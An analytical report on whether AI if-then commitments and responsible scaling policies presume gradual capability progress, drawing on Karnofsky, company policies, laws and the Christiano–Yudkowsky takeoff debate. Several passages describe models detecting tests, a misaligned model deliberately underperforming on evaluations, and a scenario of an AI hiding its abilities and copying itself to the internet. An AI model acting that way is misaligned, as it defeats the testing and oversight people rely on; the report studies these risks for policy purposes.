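# Are if-then commitments for AI neutral between views of AI risk, or do they assume gradual progress?

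## How if-then commitments work and what they need in order to work

An if-then commitment is a promise or rule that if an AI model has a certain dangerous capability, certain safeguards must be in place, and that the developer will hold back release or further development until they are. The idea dates from 2023. That October, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) asked AI companies, in *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, to publish "if-then commitments" to cover the time before regulation arrived. Holden Karnofsky's paper for the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a foreign-policy think tank, later described the format in general terms. A company's published set of such commitments is called a responsible scaling policy (RSP), though many companies use other names. By December 2025, twelve AI companies had published a policy of this kind, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI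 Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

Much of the appeal of if-then commitments is that people seem able to accept them without first agreeing about AI risk. Someone who expects dangerous models next year expects the safeguards to become compulsory soon, while someone who thinks such models will never arrive expects little more than some testing. People disagree about whether the commitments are neutral between these two views, and the disagreement is about how the parts of a commitment work.

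### Threshold, test, safeguard, delay

The "if" part is a capability threshold, the level of ability that triggers the "then" part. Karnofsky calls it a tripwire. Developers derive it from a threat model, a step-by-step account of how AI would cause a catastrophe. In a threat model for cyberattacks, a criminal group might want to shut down a power grid but have no one who can find an unknown flaw in the control software. An AI model then finds the flaw and writes the attack, and the grid goes down. The threshold is the AI ability that this chain of events requires. METR found that the most common threat models in company policies were help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research.

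The next step is a test, called an evaluation. Nobody can safely stage the real catastrophe, so testers mostly set tasks that are easier than the dangerous one. A model that fails the easy task very probably lacks the dangerous ability, but if it passes, the task can no longer rule that ability out. For that situation, Karnofsky (2024) proposed a "limit eval" in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, meaning the hardest relevant test that anyone could in principle run. He argued that if a model does well even on this test, the developer should arguably assume a strong possibility that it has crossed the threshold. Many policies also leave a safety buffer between the test result that triggers action and the dangerous ability.

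There are two main kinds of safeguards. Deployment safeguards stop users from getting dangerous help. The developer trains the model to refuse, filters its inputs and outputs, and monitors for abuse. Security safeguards protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief who has them can remove the refusals. Security needs to be ready as soon as the model exists, while deployment safeguards can wait until release.

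Another part is the delay, which distinguishes an if-then commitment from a resolution to be careful. Of the twelve policies that METR compared, nine contained conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. Under Meta's policy, for instance, the company withholds release at the "high" risk level and stops development at the "critical" one. METR's earlier post, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), added accountability to these parts, so that outsiders can find out whether the developer did what it promised.

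### Company promises and laws

When an if-then commitment is voluntary, the company writes the thresholds, runs the tests, interprets the results and may rewrite the policy. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of the policy Anthropic first issued in September 2023. Governments have encouraged such commitments without enforcing them. Under the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sixteen companies agreed to define intolerable risks and, as a last resort, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not reduce its risks to a tolerable level.

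Laws can regulate different parts of an if-then commitment. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a safety framework that covers its thresholds, but lets the developer set them. The European Union's Code of Practice, a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, is firmer about delay because signatories go ahead only if they find the risks acceptable. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) records that New York and Illinois have since joined California in passing laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a federal proposal from December 2026, would require independent testing before use or release. The institute notes that no federal law now requires a risk evaluation before release.

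Some powers to stop a model are not if-then commitments. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reports that Anthropic drafted a federal bill in 2026 that would let the government block a release if it determined that the model posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. That trigger is a judgement about imminent harm, which comes later in the causal chain than a capability threshold. Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates complained the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic said it would revise the text.

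### Takeoff, and what "slow" means

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Progress is continuous if AI reaches each level of ability from one slightly below it, and discontinuous if it makes large jumps that skip levels. People in this debate often say "slow takeoff" when they mean continuous takeoff, which can mislead because continuous progress can also be very fast. For example, an ability that doubles every three months grows sixteenfold in a year without skipping any levels.

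Gradual improvement on one measure can also hide a jump on another. Suppose an attack takes ten steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 80 percent of the time completes the attack about 11 percent of the time, while one that gets each step right 95 percent of the time completes it about 60 percent of the time. A modest improvement at each step therefore turns an unlikely attack into one that succeeds more often than not. Developers also see capabilities only in the models they train and test, so a company that makes its next model ten times larger may see a jump that would have been spread across several models if it had scaled up in smaller increments.

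### Five conditions that can fail separately

The gradualist view is the belief that dangerous abilities will arrive through intermediate steps that people can see in time to respond. Critics often accuse if-then commitments of resting on it. As a single belief it is hard to test, because it bundles together several claims:

1. People can name the danger in advance.
2. Tests reveal the dangerous ability when a model has it.
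3. The threshold comes before the danger.
4. Ability does not leap past the buffer between one test and the next.
5. Developers and governments have the time and the will to respond.

Only the claim about leaps is strictly about continuity. The other four could fail in a world of perfectly smooth progress.

Abstract dangers are the hardest to specify. One participant interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) saw an inherent struggle in drawing red lines for self-improving AI, because the more concrete a line is, the less closely it relates to the intelligence explosion people fear. Karnofsky concedes in his Carnegie Endowment paper that risks nobody has thought of may matter more than the listed ones. He answers that many threat models call for the same safeguards, above all strong security for model weights, so a policy aimed at the wrong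 danger may still help with the right one. That seems fair for theft of the weights, but less convincing for dangers that arise from what a company does with its own model.

A test can miss an ability because the testers prompted the model badly, gave it too few tools, or ran the test before someone found a better way of using the model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also reports that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. Test results can also be inconclusive. Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high either. Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution, and added that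 its own uncertainty made a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

Continuous progress guarantees that a weaker model comes before each stronger one, but not that anyone has set a threshold at one of the weaker levels. A check before public release, for example, comes too late for a danger that begins inside the company, such as the theft of an unreleased model. Even a well-placed threshold may not be enough. *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, a response to a book that predicts human extinction from advanced AI, objects that the book is too "binary" and that reality is much more continuous. A commenter on the post replied that what matters is the gap between failures people can observe and learn from and a failure that "kills the observer". Smooth progress does not close that gap, because lessons from the survivable failures still have to hold for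 the fatal one.

Company policies have relied on continuity most openly in the buffer. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute (training computation adjusted for better algorithms) and aimed for a sixfold buffer. A year later Anthropic reported that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish that buffer, because it could not predict the buffer confidently with its techniques. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It judged the risk to be minimal "at present, where capability improvements happen more smoothly with scale", a reason that would no longer apply if improvement stopped being smooth.

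Even an early, accurate warning has no effect unless somebody acts on it, and developers can have reasons not to. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, report Anthropic's own argument that the burdensome consequences of declaring a threshold crossed gave it an incentive not to do so. In February 2026, the company also dropped its commitment to pause, arguing that a developer who stops alone falls behind less careful ones.

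### The timing condition

Part of this comes down to arithmetic. Call the time between a threshold being crossed and the moment catastrophe becomes possible the lead time. In the worst case a model crosses the threshold the day after a test, and nobody notices until the next one. Then people need time to read the results and decide, and after that they need time to build whatever safeguards are missing. So an if-then commitment works in time only if

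lead time > interval between tests + time to read results and decide + time to build safeguards

This inequality is this report's own framing and does not come from any company policy or law. It assumes that the test works and that the threshold measures the right thing.

A credible halt removes the last term, the time needed to build safeguards. If the developer really stops, the dangerous model is not created, or does not get out, while engineers build them, so safety no longer depends on whether that work takes six months or six years. It still depends on how long it takes to notice the danger and decide to stop.

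In an invented example, a company tests every 3 months, needs 2 months to read the results and decide, and needs 6 months to build its safeguards. It therefore needs 11 months of lead time, or 5 if it halts while it builds the safeguards. The company acts when a model is three doublings of ability short of the danger, and the number of months this buffer gives it depends on the pace of progress.

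| Ability doubles every | Lead time | Without a halt (11 months needed) | With a halt (5 months needed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 12 months | In time, by 1 month | In time, by 7 months |
| 2 months | 6 months | Too late, by 5 months | In time, by 1 month |
| 1 month | 3 months | Too late, by 8 months | Too late, by 2 months |

Progress is continuous in every row, but the commitment still fails in the bottom row because the company has too little time, even though it is willing to stop. More frequent tests, faster decisions or a wider buffer would help. Building safeguards before a model reaches the threshold shortens the last term, which is one reason Karnofsky wants companies to use their commitments as a schedule for safety work.

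A credible halt has to cover whatever makes the model dangerous. Stopping a release does not prevent theft, and stopping training does not address the risk from a model that staff already use. The halt also has to hold under competition. METR in 2023 and Karnofsky in 2024 both described escape clauses that let a developer continue if a less careful rival is close to overtaking it. There are reasons for such a clause, but once a developer invokes it, safeguards again have to be built within the available lead time. The developer would invoke it in a close race, when that time is likely to be short.

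### The two charges

Pessimists object that if-then commitments depend on a warning that may never come. They argue that an AI system could become able to cause a catastrophe before any test gives warning, or so soon after the warning that no one can respond, and that extinction would leave no second chance. *Taking control* (2023) argues that responsible scaling policies treat advanced AI as safe until someone proves otherwise, and that intervening only once a risk has materialised is self-defeating when the risk is extinction. Pessimists want limits that apply before anyone has found a dangerous capability.

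The optimists object to the "if". They say that writing a threshold into a policy or law already treats a speculative danger as a serious prospect, and makes developers run tests, complete paperwork and risk delays because of speculation about models that do not exist. Another participant in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* worried that red lines drawn too early could hinder beneficial development. Karnofsky acknowledges that some people think weighing such benefits and drawbacks ahead of time will never be useful. For them, even a commitment that demands little today is a concession, because it settles in advance which dangers count and what would justify stopping.

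## The 2024 bioweapons example and the claim of neutrality

Holden Karnofsky made the case for neutrality in a September 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. He had worked with METR on responsible scaling policies the year before. He is married to the president of Anthropic and through her had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. The paper works through one commitment about weapons of mass destruction in detail and leaves out the commercial and legal considerations that affect a company's policy.

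### A commitment about weapons advice

The danger in the example is that an AI model could stand in for a human expert who advises on making chemical or biological weapons. Few people have that expertise, and very few of them want to use it to kill. Everyone with access to such a model would have an expert adviser, including people who have the motive but lack the skill. Karnofsky adds that the danger depends on more than AI, because strict enough controls on key materials and DNA synthesis might keep such weapons out of reach even for someone with good advice.

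His threshold is based on a person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, and no deep experience in the field. A model crosses the threshold if its advice would give that person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10 percent, of producing and releasing a weapon that does catastrophic damage. He leaves open how much damage counts as catastrophic, but offers the trillions of dollars lost to Covid-19 as a reference point.

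If a model has this ability, the developer may deploy it only in ways that reliably prevent a determined person from getting the advice, and must store the weights where a terrorist would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy the model, or even keep it. Karnofsky expected this to mean in practice that developers would pause development once there were warning signs that a model was approaching the threshold.

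Limits on deployment were hard to enforce in 2024. Users could get past a model's refusals with jailbreaks, which are certain patterns of dialogue, and Karnofsky saw no guarantee that researchers would fix this by any particular date. Open models, whose weights the developer publishes, are a difficult case because anyone can remove their refusals. Karnofsky saw an argument for forbidding open release above the threshold, but thought the large benefits of open release had to be considered too, and left the question undecided.

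### From an impossible experiment to a set of questions

The most direct test of whether a model had crossed this threshold is an experiment that nobody can run. Researchers would recruit people who fit the description, give them basic equipment, textbooks, a search engine and the model, and tell them to produce and release a weapon. A control group would get everything except the model. If the people with the model succeeded reasonably often, and more often than the control group, the model would be over the threshold.

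Karnofsky describes three more practical substitutes, each further from the real question:

1. A laboratory study with a harmless stand-in. Participants attempt tasks that are as hard as the hardest parts of the real process but involve nothing dangerous. Such a study is expensive and takes a long time.
2. A study with a human in the place of the AI. Some participants can message an expert and others cannot. Researchers learn which steps defeat people and when advice helps, and can turn the transcripts into quick automated tests. One such test might ask a model to diagnose a problem from a participant's photograph.
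3. Questions about chemistry and biology. These were the most common kind of test in 2024, and they are much easier for a model than advising someone through the whole process.

The study with human experts can also undermine the threat model. If an expert cannot guide novices through the work by text message, an AI that only matches the expert probably cannot either. Question sets are good for ruling out the danger while models are weak, but a model that has memorised similar questions can look more capable than it is.

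A safety buffer lets the developer act before a model crosses the threshold, but how much it helps depends on how often the developer tests. Karnofsky cites OpenAI's policy at the time, which was to test whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough. Spacing tests by compute rather than by months means that they happen more often when scaling is faster, but this does not help if a model's ability jumps within a single doubling.

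The weapons threshold has since been tried in practice. Anthropic put its safeguards in place as a precaution in May 2025 and later judged the burden on the company reasonable. It also supported a large laboratory trial, the slower and more informative kind of test. The results were ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. The episode is good evidence that a company can have safeguards in place before anyone has demonstrated the danger, but weaker evidence that thresholds can be used to measure a model's capabilities, because the tests did not establish whether a model had crossed this one.

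### What each side accepts

Karnofsky called the commitment "an appealing compromise" between people who think the capability could emerge imminently and people who think it is very far off, if it ever comes. The first group therefore expects safeguards soon, while the second expects to pay for little beyond the tests. They need to agree only that certain situations would call for certain safeguards.

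The sceptic's side of this bargain is cheap only if false alarms are rare. For someone who is sure the capability will not arrive,

expected cost = cost of testing + (chance of a false alarm × cost of safeguards)

Suppose, with invented figures, that testing a model costs $1 million and the safeguards cost $50 million. The sceptic expects to pay $2 million if the chance of a false alarm is 2 percent, but $26 million if it is 50 percent. Of that $26 million, $25 million is for protection against something the sceptic does not believe in.

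A wider safety buffer makes it less likely that a dangerous model slips through, but more likely that a harmless one triggers the commitment. People who accept the same if-then statement will therefore disagree about how wide the buffer should be, depending on their views of AI risk. To a sceptic, Anthropic's precaution in 2025 could look like a false alarm that nobody can confirm or refute. That was tolerable because the safeguards were not very burdensome. A long pause would be much harder to accept on the same kind of evidence.

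Karnofsky writes that tests will probably never fully rule out a dangerous capability, and he doubts that the if-then format can be conservative enough for some people who think the risk is huge and imminent. The compromise is therefore aimed at a broad middle, and the most worried people can understand it and still have a reason to refuse it.

In a later article, *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI Products*, Karnofsky (2024) responded to two groups that both cite the immature science of AI risk. One wants development to wait until the science matures, and the other wants regulation to wait. He replied that maturity could take decades, and that companies could meanwhile treat their commitments like new products, releasing a rough version early and improving it with experience. That is a reasonable answer to a demand for certainty, but it also makes if-then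 commitments depend on having enough time to gain that experience.

### When a danger arrives and how it arrives

One person may expect AI to become a capable adviser on biological weapons in 2027, and another in 2060. Both may still expect the same events, in which models gradually get better at biology, tests detect the improvement, the developer adds safeguards, and the model will not help a would-be attacker. An if-then commitment suits both people because it requires little until tests begin to detect improvement.

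A third person thinks the capability will appear between two tests, or that the tests will miss it, or that the harm will come from something no test measures. Changing the date does not address this person's disagreement, which is about how the danger arrives. The commitment assumes that the capability will show up in a test before the harm occurs, with enough time left for someone to act. Karnofsky's argument therefore establishes neutrality about timing, but not about the form the danger takes.

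Fast progress is also a reason to make if-then commitments. Karnofsky argues that preparing for models that do not yet exist is very difficult but may be necessary if dangerous capabilities could emerge rapidly while safeguards take a long time to develop. Agreeing on a threshold and a response in advance can shorten the time needed to decide what to do when a model reaches the threshold, although it cannot lengthen the lead time before dangerous capabilities emerge.

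Even the neutrality about timing weakens when the danger is expected soon. Karnofsky's example timetable began with one or two years of voluntary policies, followed by formal standards and outside audits. Regulation based on tested practices might come in two years or so. He warned that if extremely dangerous capabilities arrived within the next few years, nobody should assume that if-then commitments would be ready to contain them, although they might help. Someone who expected the danger in 2026 therefore had less reason to accept the compromise than someone who expected it in 2036.

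The later article contains a similar difficulty. Karnofsky writes that firm answers about AI and weapons may be impossible to get until models clearly pose the risk, and that by then the risk may be significant. Companies can at least revise their policies quickly, but governments face another political fight each time they change a law. He therefore suggests laws that require companies to have risk practices with certain broad features, such as outside audits, and leave the details to the companies.

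### Choosing what goes on the list

In December 2024, Karnofsky extended the approach to six capabilities in a sketch of possible thresholds. He kept the example of a model that advises a novice on weapons, and added a model that could raise a moderately resourced state's weapons programme to the level of a top team of experts. For cyberattack he proposed one threshold for broad skill that would let such a state match the leading intelligence services, and a narrower one for finding and exploiting valuable software flaws much faster. The last two capabilities were political and commercial persuasion at far lower cost, and the automation of AI research.

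One of Karnofsky's criteria for including a capability was a nontrivial chance of causing more than $100 billion in harm, or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion. Another was that the capability might emerge relatively soon. Both criteria require people to make judgements about AI risk before any test takes place. Two people can agree on what to do if a capability appears and still disagree about whether to put it on the list and spend money testing for it. Karnofsky acknowledged that no one had yet published an in-depth analysis of any of the threat models. He argued that AI companies do not wait for thorough cost-benefit studies before building more powerful systems, so they should not wait for them before committing to safeguards.

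He left some harms out because people can learn from them as they happen. If AI makes fraud easier, for example, the early cases may lead banks to invest in better detection before losses become very large. He kept thresholds for dangers where that kind of learning might come too late. For those, the warning has to come from test results, because even the early disasters would do too much harm.

### Five ways for the danger to arrive

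The five conditions from the previous section are much more likely to hold under some threat models than others. The table gives a rough judgement for each, assuming the developer wants to keep its commitment.

| Threat model | Can people name it in advance? | Do tests reveal it? | Does a threshold come before the harm? | Could ability leap past the buffer? | Is there time and will to respond? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
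| Weapons help for novices | Yes | They rule it out early, then become ambiguous | Yes, if tests precede release and the weights are secure | Possibly | Yes, in Anthropic's case in 2025 |
| Cyberattack | Yes, though the scale is uncertain | Fairly well | Yes, but the right level is hard to choose | Possibly | Some, especially if defenders get access first |
| A misaligned model that hides its abilities | Yes | Not reliably | Only on paper | Yes, and nobody might notice | Only if other evidence exposes it |
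| Sudden self-improvement | Only in outline | Partly | Only if it sits well below full automation | Yes | Very little time |
| Cumulative harm | As a trend | No | There is no obvious place for one | No leap needed | Time, but weak incentives |

If-then commitments are best suited to the risk that AI helps novices make weapons. The harm requires a person to do physical work after getting the advice, and Karnofsky's imagined attacker would need months to do it. That leaves time for refusals, monitoring and ordinary policing to have an effect.

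Tests for cyberattack can be more realistic than any lawful weapons test. Karnofsky suggested giving a model to professionals and having them attack organisations that have agreed to it, then report the flaws they find. Interpreting the result is harder, because the same skill helps defenders find and patch those flaws. He thought the argument for very high damages was probably weaker here than for some of his other thresholds. He used NotPetya, a 2017 attack with estimated damages of $10 billion, as a reference point. He suggested that if a model crossed the threshold, the developer might study how much it helps attackers and defenders before releasing it widely or building a stronger one. The response has to be quicker than with weapons, since an attacker who has the software needs no laboratory.

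A misaligned model, meaning one with goals its developers did not intend, could defeat the commitment at the testing stage by deliberately scoring low.

Critics are right that if-then commitments need gradual progress when the risk is sudden self-improvement. Karnofsky's threshold for AI research is a model that can do all the work of a leading company's research teams at similar cost, or one that dramatically speeds up progress compared with 2022 to 2024. The top teams at the time had at most a few hundred researchers and engineers each, and he estimated that such a model could be equivalent to adding hundreds of thousands. Better weapons advice and cyberattacks, and models with dangerous goals, might all follow quickly, so he thought it might be important to prepare for a wide range of risks before anyone reached the threshold.

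In the weapons example, each danger has its own test and safeguards, but for automated research a single threshold has to stand in for several later ones, because there may be no time to test for them separately. This can work if research speeds up slowly enough for the developer to notice the early stages and stop. If a model goes from modest help to full automation between two tests, the developer must already have done most of the preparation. Some of the tests are also slow, since a realistic research project can take months.

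### Harm without a decisive event

Cumulative harm creates the opposite problem. Karnofsky concedes that if-then commitments suit risks people can prevent in advance, and that risks that build up over many smaller incidents may be too hard to anticipate. It may be better to watch for those and react.

The best-developed example is *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025), which argues that humanity could permanently lose its influence without any sudden jump in AI capabilities. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, consumers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does the work more cheaply, companies that keep humans in charge lose business to companies that don't. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. The companies that gain from this change can spend some of their new wealth on shaping politics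 and culture, which makes the change harder to reverse.

A capability threshold is hard to place in this story. A test might find that a model does accounts as well as an accountant, which is no reason to withhold it. The harm depends on how many employers use such models, who receives the profits and what governments do about it, none of which is a property of the model. The economy might even appear to be thriving. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) accordingly places much of this risk's management after deployment, in how society adopts AI and whether people can still meet their basic needs.

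An if-then rule could also have a social trigger. For example, it could require a government to tax or restrict the use of AI if workers' share of national income fell below a certain level. Kulveit and colleagues want ways to measure how much influence people have lost, but their argument suggests that by the time this share fell, the businesses and officials who benefit would be better placed to block the response.

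The scenario is still an argument from incentives. Kulveit and colleagues report that labour's share of US national output has stayed at around 60 percent for more than a century, so the decline they fear had not appeared in one of their central figures. But the argument can expose a gap in if-then commitments without being certain. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises several accounts of this kind and argues that they share an assumption of uninterrupted technological progress. If continuity were all that if-then commitments needed, they should work best under those conditions. They still fit poorly, because they also need the harm to have a recognisable point, so that a threshold can be set before it.

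Bengio and colleagues described a similar route in the 2023 paper that called for if-then commitments. They warned that AI systems might not need to scheme for influence if people handed it over, as companies, governments and armies cut back on human checks to keep up with their rivals. The commitments they asked for would take effect when a company found a specific red-line capability in its own system. They proposed national institutions and international agreements to address the risks of competition and dependence.

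## The takeoff-speed debate behind the first responsible scaling policies

Some of the people who worked on responsible scaling policies in 2023 had already spent years arguing about takeoff. The most prominent was Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's work on aligning language models and was at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) when Filan (2021) interviewed him. His essay *Takeoff Speeds* (2018) is the best-known case for continuous takeoff, so critics who say that if-then commitments assume gradual progress can point to his work on both. The essay makes a prediction about economic growth and gives an argument for it, and the policies depend much more on the argument than on the prediction.

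### A prediction about economic growth

Christiano measured takeoff by how long world output takes to double. He called takeoff slow if output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) puts the current doubling time at about 25 years. Christiano was therefore predicting an intermediate stage that would be hard to overlook, with the economy growing about six times faster than it does today.

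That is slow only compared with the alternative. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, compares this definition with those of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, for whom a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Christiano's slow takeoff could easily be moderate on Bostrom's scale. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Tom Davidson, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, later modelled takeoff and estimated about a 15 percent chance that it would last less than a year, even without any jumps. Alexander's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares this kind of progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep.

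Under Christiano's definition, even perfectly smooth progress can count as fast. In a comment on *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, he used a simple model in which AI is a perfect substitute for human workers, so total output is human output plus AI output. In that model, the dividing line between slow and fast is roughly a tripling of AI output every year. The table below fixes human output at 100 and adds an invented, steeper case in which AI output grows tenfold a year. Year 0 is the start of the first one-year doubling.

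| Year | Total output if AI output triples each year | Total output if AI output grows tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 101 | 100 |
| −3 | 104 | 100 |
| −2 | 111 | 100 |
| −1 | 133 | 101 |
| 0 | 200 | 112.5 |
| 1 | 400 | 225 |

If AI output triples each year, the economy almost doubles in the four years before its first one-year doubling, and a little growth in human output would complete that four-year doubling. If AI output grows tenfold each year, the economy grows by only an eighth in the four years before its first one-year doubling. AI output follows a smooth curve in both cases.

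In the steeper case, a company that tested its models could see them improving for years while economists saw almost no change in growth statistics. An if-then commitment relies on the company's tests, so it can work without warning from those statistics, but steep growth leaves little time for it to work.

Christiano was never certain of slow takeoff. He first gave fast takeoff, as he defined it, about a 30 percent chance. In the later comment he raised this to 40–50 percent, but almost all of that probability was for scenarios close to the line between slow and fast takeoff. He gave much more abrupt scenarios, which he called "teleportation", less than a 10 percent chance.

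### Why a weaker version should come first

The prediction rests on two premises. A worse version of something is easier to build than a good one, and a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI would affect the world almost as much. If both are true, merely very powerful AI will have transformed the world before anyone builds incredibly powerful AI. Christiano thought this reasoning had a great historical record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

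AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reaches a similar view. The group measures the size of a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate would have produced the same improvement. It found no convincing reason to think a large jump is more likely in AI than in technologies in general, where such jumps are very rare, but it considers the question open.

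Christiano took the comparison with chimpanzees more seriously than any other objection. As Alexander describes it, the steps from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee and from chimpanzee to human each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, but the first changed little and the second led to language, mathematics and spaceships. A developer might likewise scale up its models many times with modest results, then scale up once more and get something that could take over the world. If the history of AI since 1955 corresponds to the 500 million years since the Cambrian, the seven million years between chimpanzees and humans correspond to about one year. Alexander calls that comparison very forced.

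Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science or invent technology. It acts on individuals, who gain little from passing on knowledge, but a group that accumulates knowledge gains enormously. Simple changes that would have made chimpanzees far better at technology could therefore go unused for a long time. AI developers want useful systems from the start, so he expected them to adopt such improvements as soon as they are available. Alexander compares evolution to a company that makes excellent products for years without a sales department. Its sales leap when it finally opens one, but few companies would go without one for so long.

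*Continuing the takeoffs debate* disputes whether developers are so different. It gives 50 percent confidence that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and only 30 percent that humans will continually pursue every simple and powerful change to their AI systems. A whole field can overlook an important idea, as when researchers neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons*. If researchers find such an idea only once they have a lot of computing power to exploit it, the resulting jump could be larger than if they had found it earlier.

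The post also describes how a small change in one ability can have a large effect on another. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90 percent of the time, the skill passes through about ten learners before an error. At 95 percent it passes through about twenty, so a modest gain in copying accuracy doubles how long a culture can preserve what it knows. The post reports only a slight shift in its author's view towards expecting a very fast takeoff, and notes that Christiano's scenario is itself much faster than any mainstream view.

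A related objection is that AI might cross a critical threshold, as a nuclear pile does when its reaction becomes self-sustaining. An AI below some level of generality could learn only certain things, while a more general one could keep learning without limit. Christiano expected AI to cross this threshold long before it transformed the world. He thought researchers were already able to build systems that would learn anything given enough time, but had no reason to, because the systems would be extremely slow. On this view, the first system past the threshold would be unimpressive, and its successors would gradually become useful.

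He gave a similar reply about self-improvement, arguing that AI will be mediocre at improving AI before it is great at it, so research should speed up in stages. This makes an early warning more likely, but we can't infer from it how long the stages will last.

### Yudkowsky's answers in 2021

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the best-known defender of the opposite view. In September 2021 he went through *Takeoff Speeds* passage by passage, then discussed it with Christiano. Yudkowsky expected economic growth to stay at around 5 percent a year, with no intermediate stage of 30 percent growth, until AI killed everyone within seconds.

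He accepted that there would always be an earlier, slightly weaker system, but denied that it would give a useful warning. An hour before the first nuclear pile in Chicago became self-sustaining, the pile was almost self-sustaining but produced hardly any net power. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but these were not aircraft that flew 80 percent slower.

Yudkowsky objects to the second premise, that a slightly worse system has almost the same effect. A system built on 19 of the 20 necessary ideas might not have 95 percent of the final system's ability, and a system with 95 percent of the ability might not have even 10 percent of the effect. He gave the example of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which added little to earlier AI technology but broke the previous trend in Go performance. Gradual technical progress can therefore produce a jump in ability, and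 even when ability also grows gradually, its effect on the world can jump.

The attacks of 11 September 2001 are his clearest example of a jump in events. Nobody had to fly a small plane into a building and kill 100 people before others could fly large planes into buildings and kill 3,000. Even if there had been a smaller attack, the world's response would not have been proportionately smaller. This is a good reason not to wait for a small AI disaster before acting, but it is less damaging to if-then commitments, which rely on tests to detect an ability before anyone uses it to do harm. To show that these commitments fail too, a critic has to explain why the tests would miss the ability.

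In Yudkowsky's example, an AI's behaviour changes all at once, even though its ability to conceal may have grown smoothly. The AI has goals its developers did not intend and can hide 95 percent of the meaning of its actions. It expects to be caught, so it does nothing suspicious until it is sure it can hide everything, and then it acts. Alexander adds an example with invented numbers, in which an AI with an IQ of 200 believes it needs 800 to build a weapon that could destroy humanity, and its IQ doubles every six months. It can behave well for a year and pretend to be weaker than it is. More frequent tests would not help if the AI deliberately failed them.

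Another of his arguments matters for the growth prediction but much less for the policies. Regulation delays the use of new technology, so an AI might be able to drive cars long before governments let it. AI could therefore become very capable with little effect on the economy. Growth figures would then not provide the warning, but the developer could still get it by testing the model.

Yudkowsky also doubted that people would respond well to a warning. Christiano had written that everyone would probably be "freaking out" before incredibly powerful AI arrived. Yudkowsky pointed to the Covid pandemic, when rich countries did not rush to build more vaccine factories once they had most of the doses they needed. He thought operators might even welcome an AI that had begun to avoid detection, because it would seem to have learned what they disapproved of. If they recognised the danger and stopped,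 he expected that they would be unable to fix the system and that another developer would go ahead.

Yudkowsky sketched how these failures could combine during self-improvement, stressing that this was only one possibility among many. An AI inside DeepMind helps to build better AIs, and its successors become good enough to excite the staff. While the staff debate whether to alert "Holden", presumably Karnofsky, they give the system ten times as much hardware, and they decide not to alert him. The AI then works out that it should hide its abilities and copies itself elsewhere on the internet. In this story, people get a warning but fail to use it before the AI starts hiding its abilities.

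Christiano could reply that a weaker AI would try the same thing earlier and fail. But a failed attempt would help only if people noticed it and learned the right lesson, and the AI Yudkowsky describes has a reason to wait until it expects to succeed. Historical analogies do little to settle this because, as Alexander observed, each man had examples that suited him. Yudkowsky could cite nuclear bombs, AlphaGo and Bitcoin, while Christiano could cite ships, computers and chess programs.

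### From forecasts to policy

Christiano had written in 2018 that if takeoff was slow, AI's coming transformation of the world would be obvious well before AI killed people on a large scale. Researchers could experiment with different approaches to safety, and policymakers would have time to respond. But all this might happen within a few years, so people could easily fail unless they prepared in advance. If-then commitments rest on similar reasoning, that a warning will come but leave little time to act, so people need to prepare before it does.

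Others in the field also made the connection. *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention*, an issue of an AI alignment newsletter, summarised conversations with four optimistic researchers, including Christiano. They thought sudden jumps were relatively unlikely and expected AI researchers to try to fix the problem as evidence of it grew. Alexander wrote in 2022 that people who expect a slower takeoff should work more on steering governments and companies, and less on getting every technical detail right beforehand.

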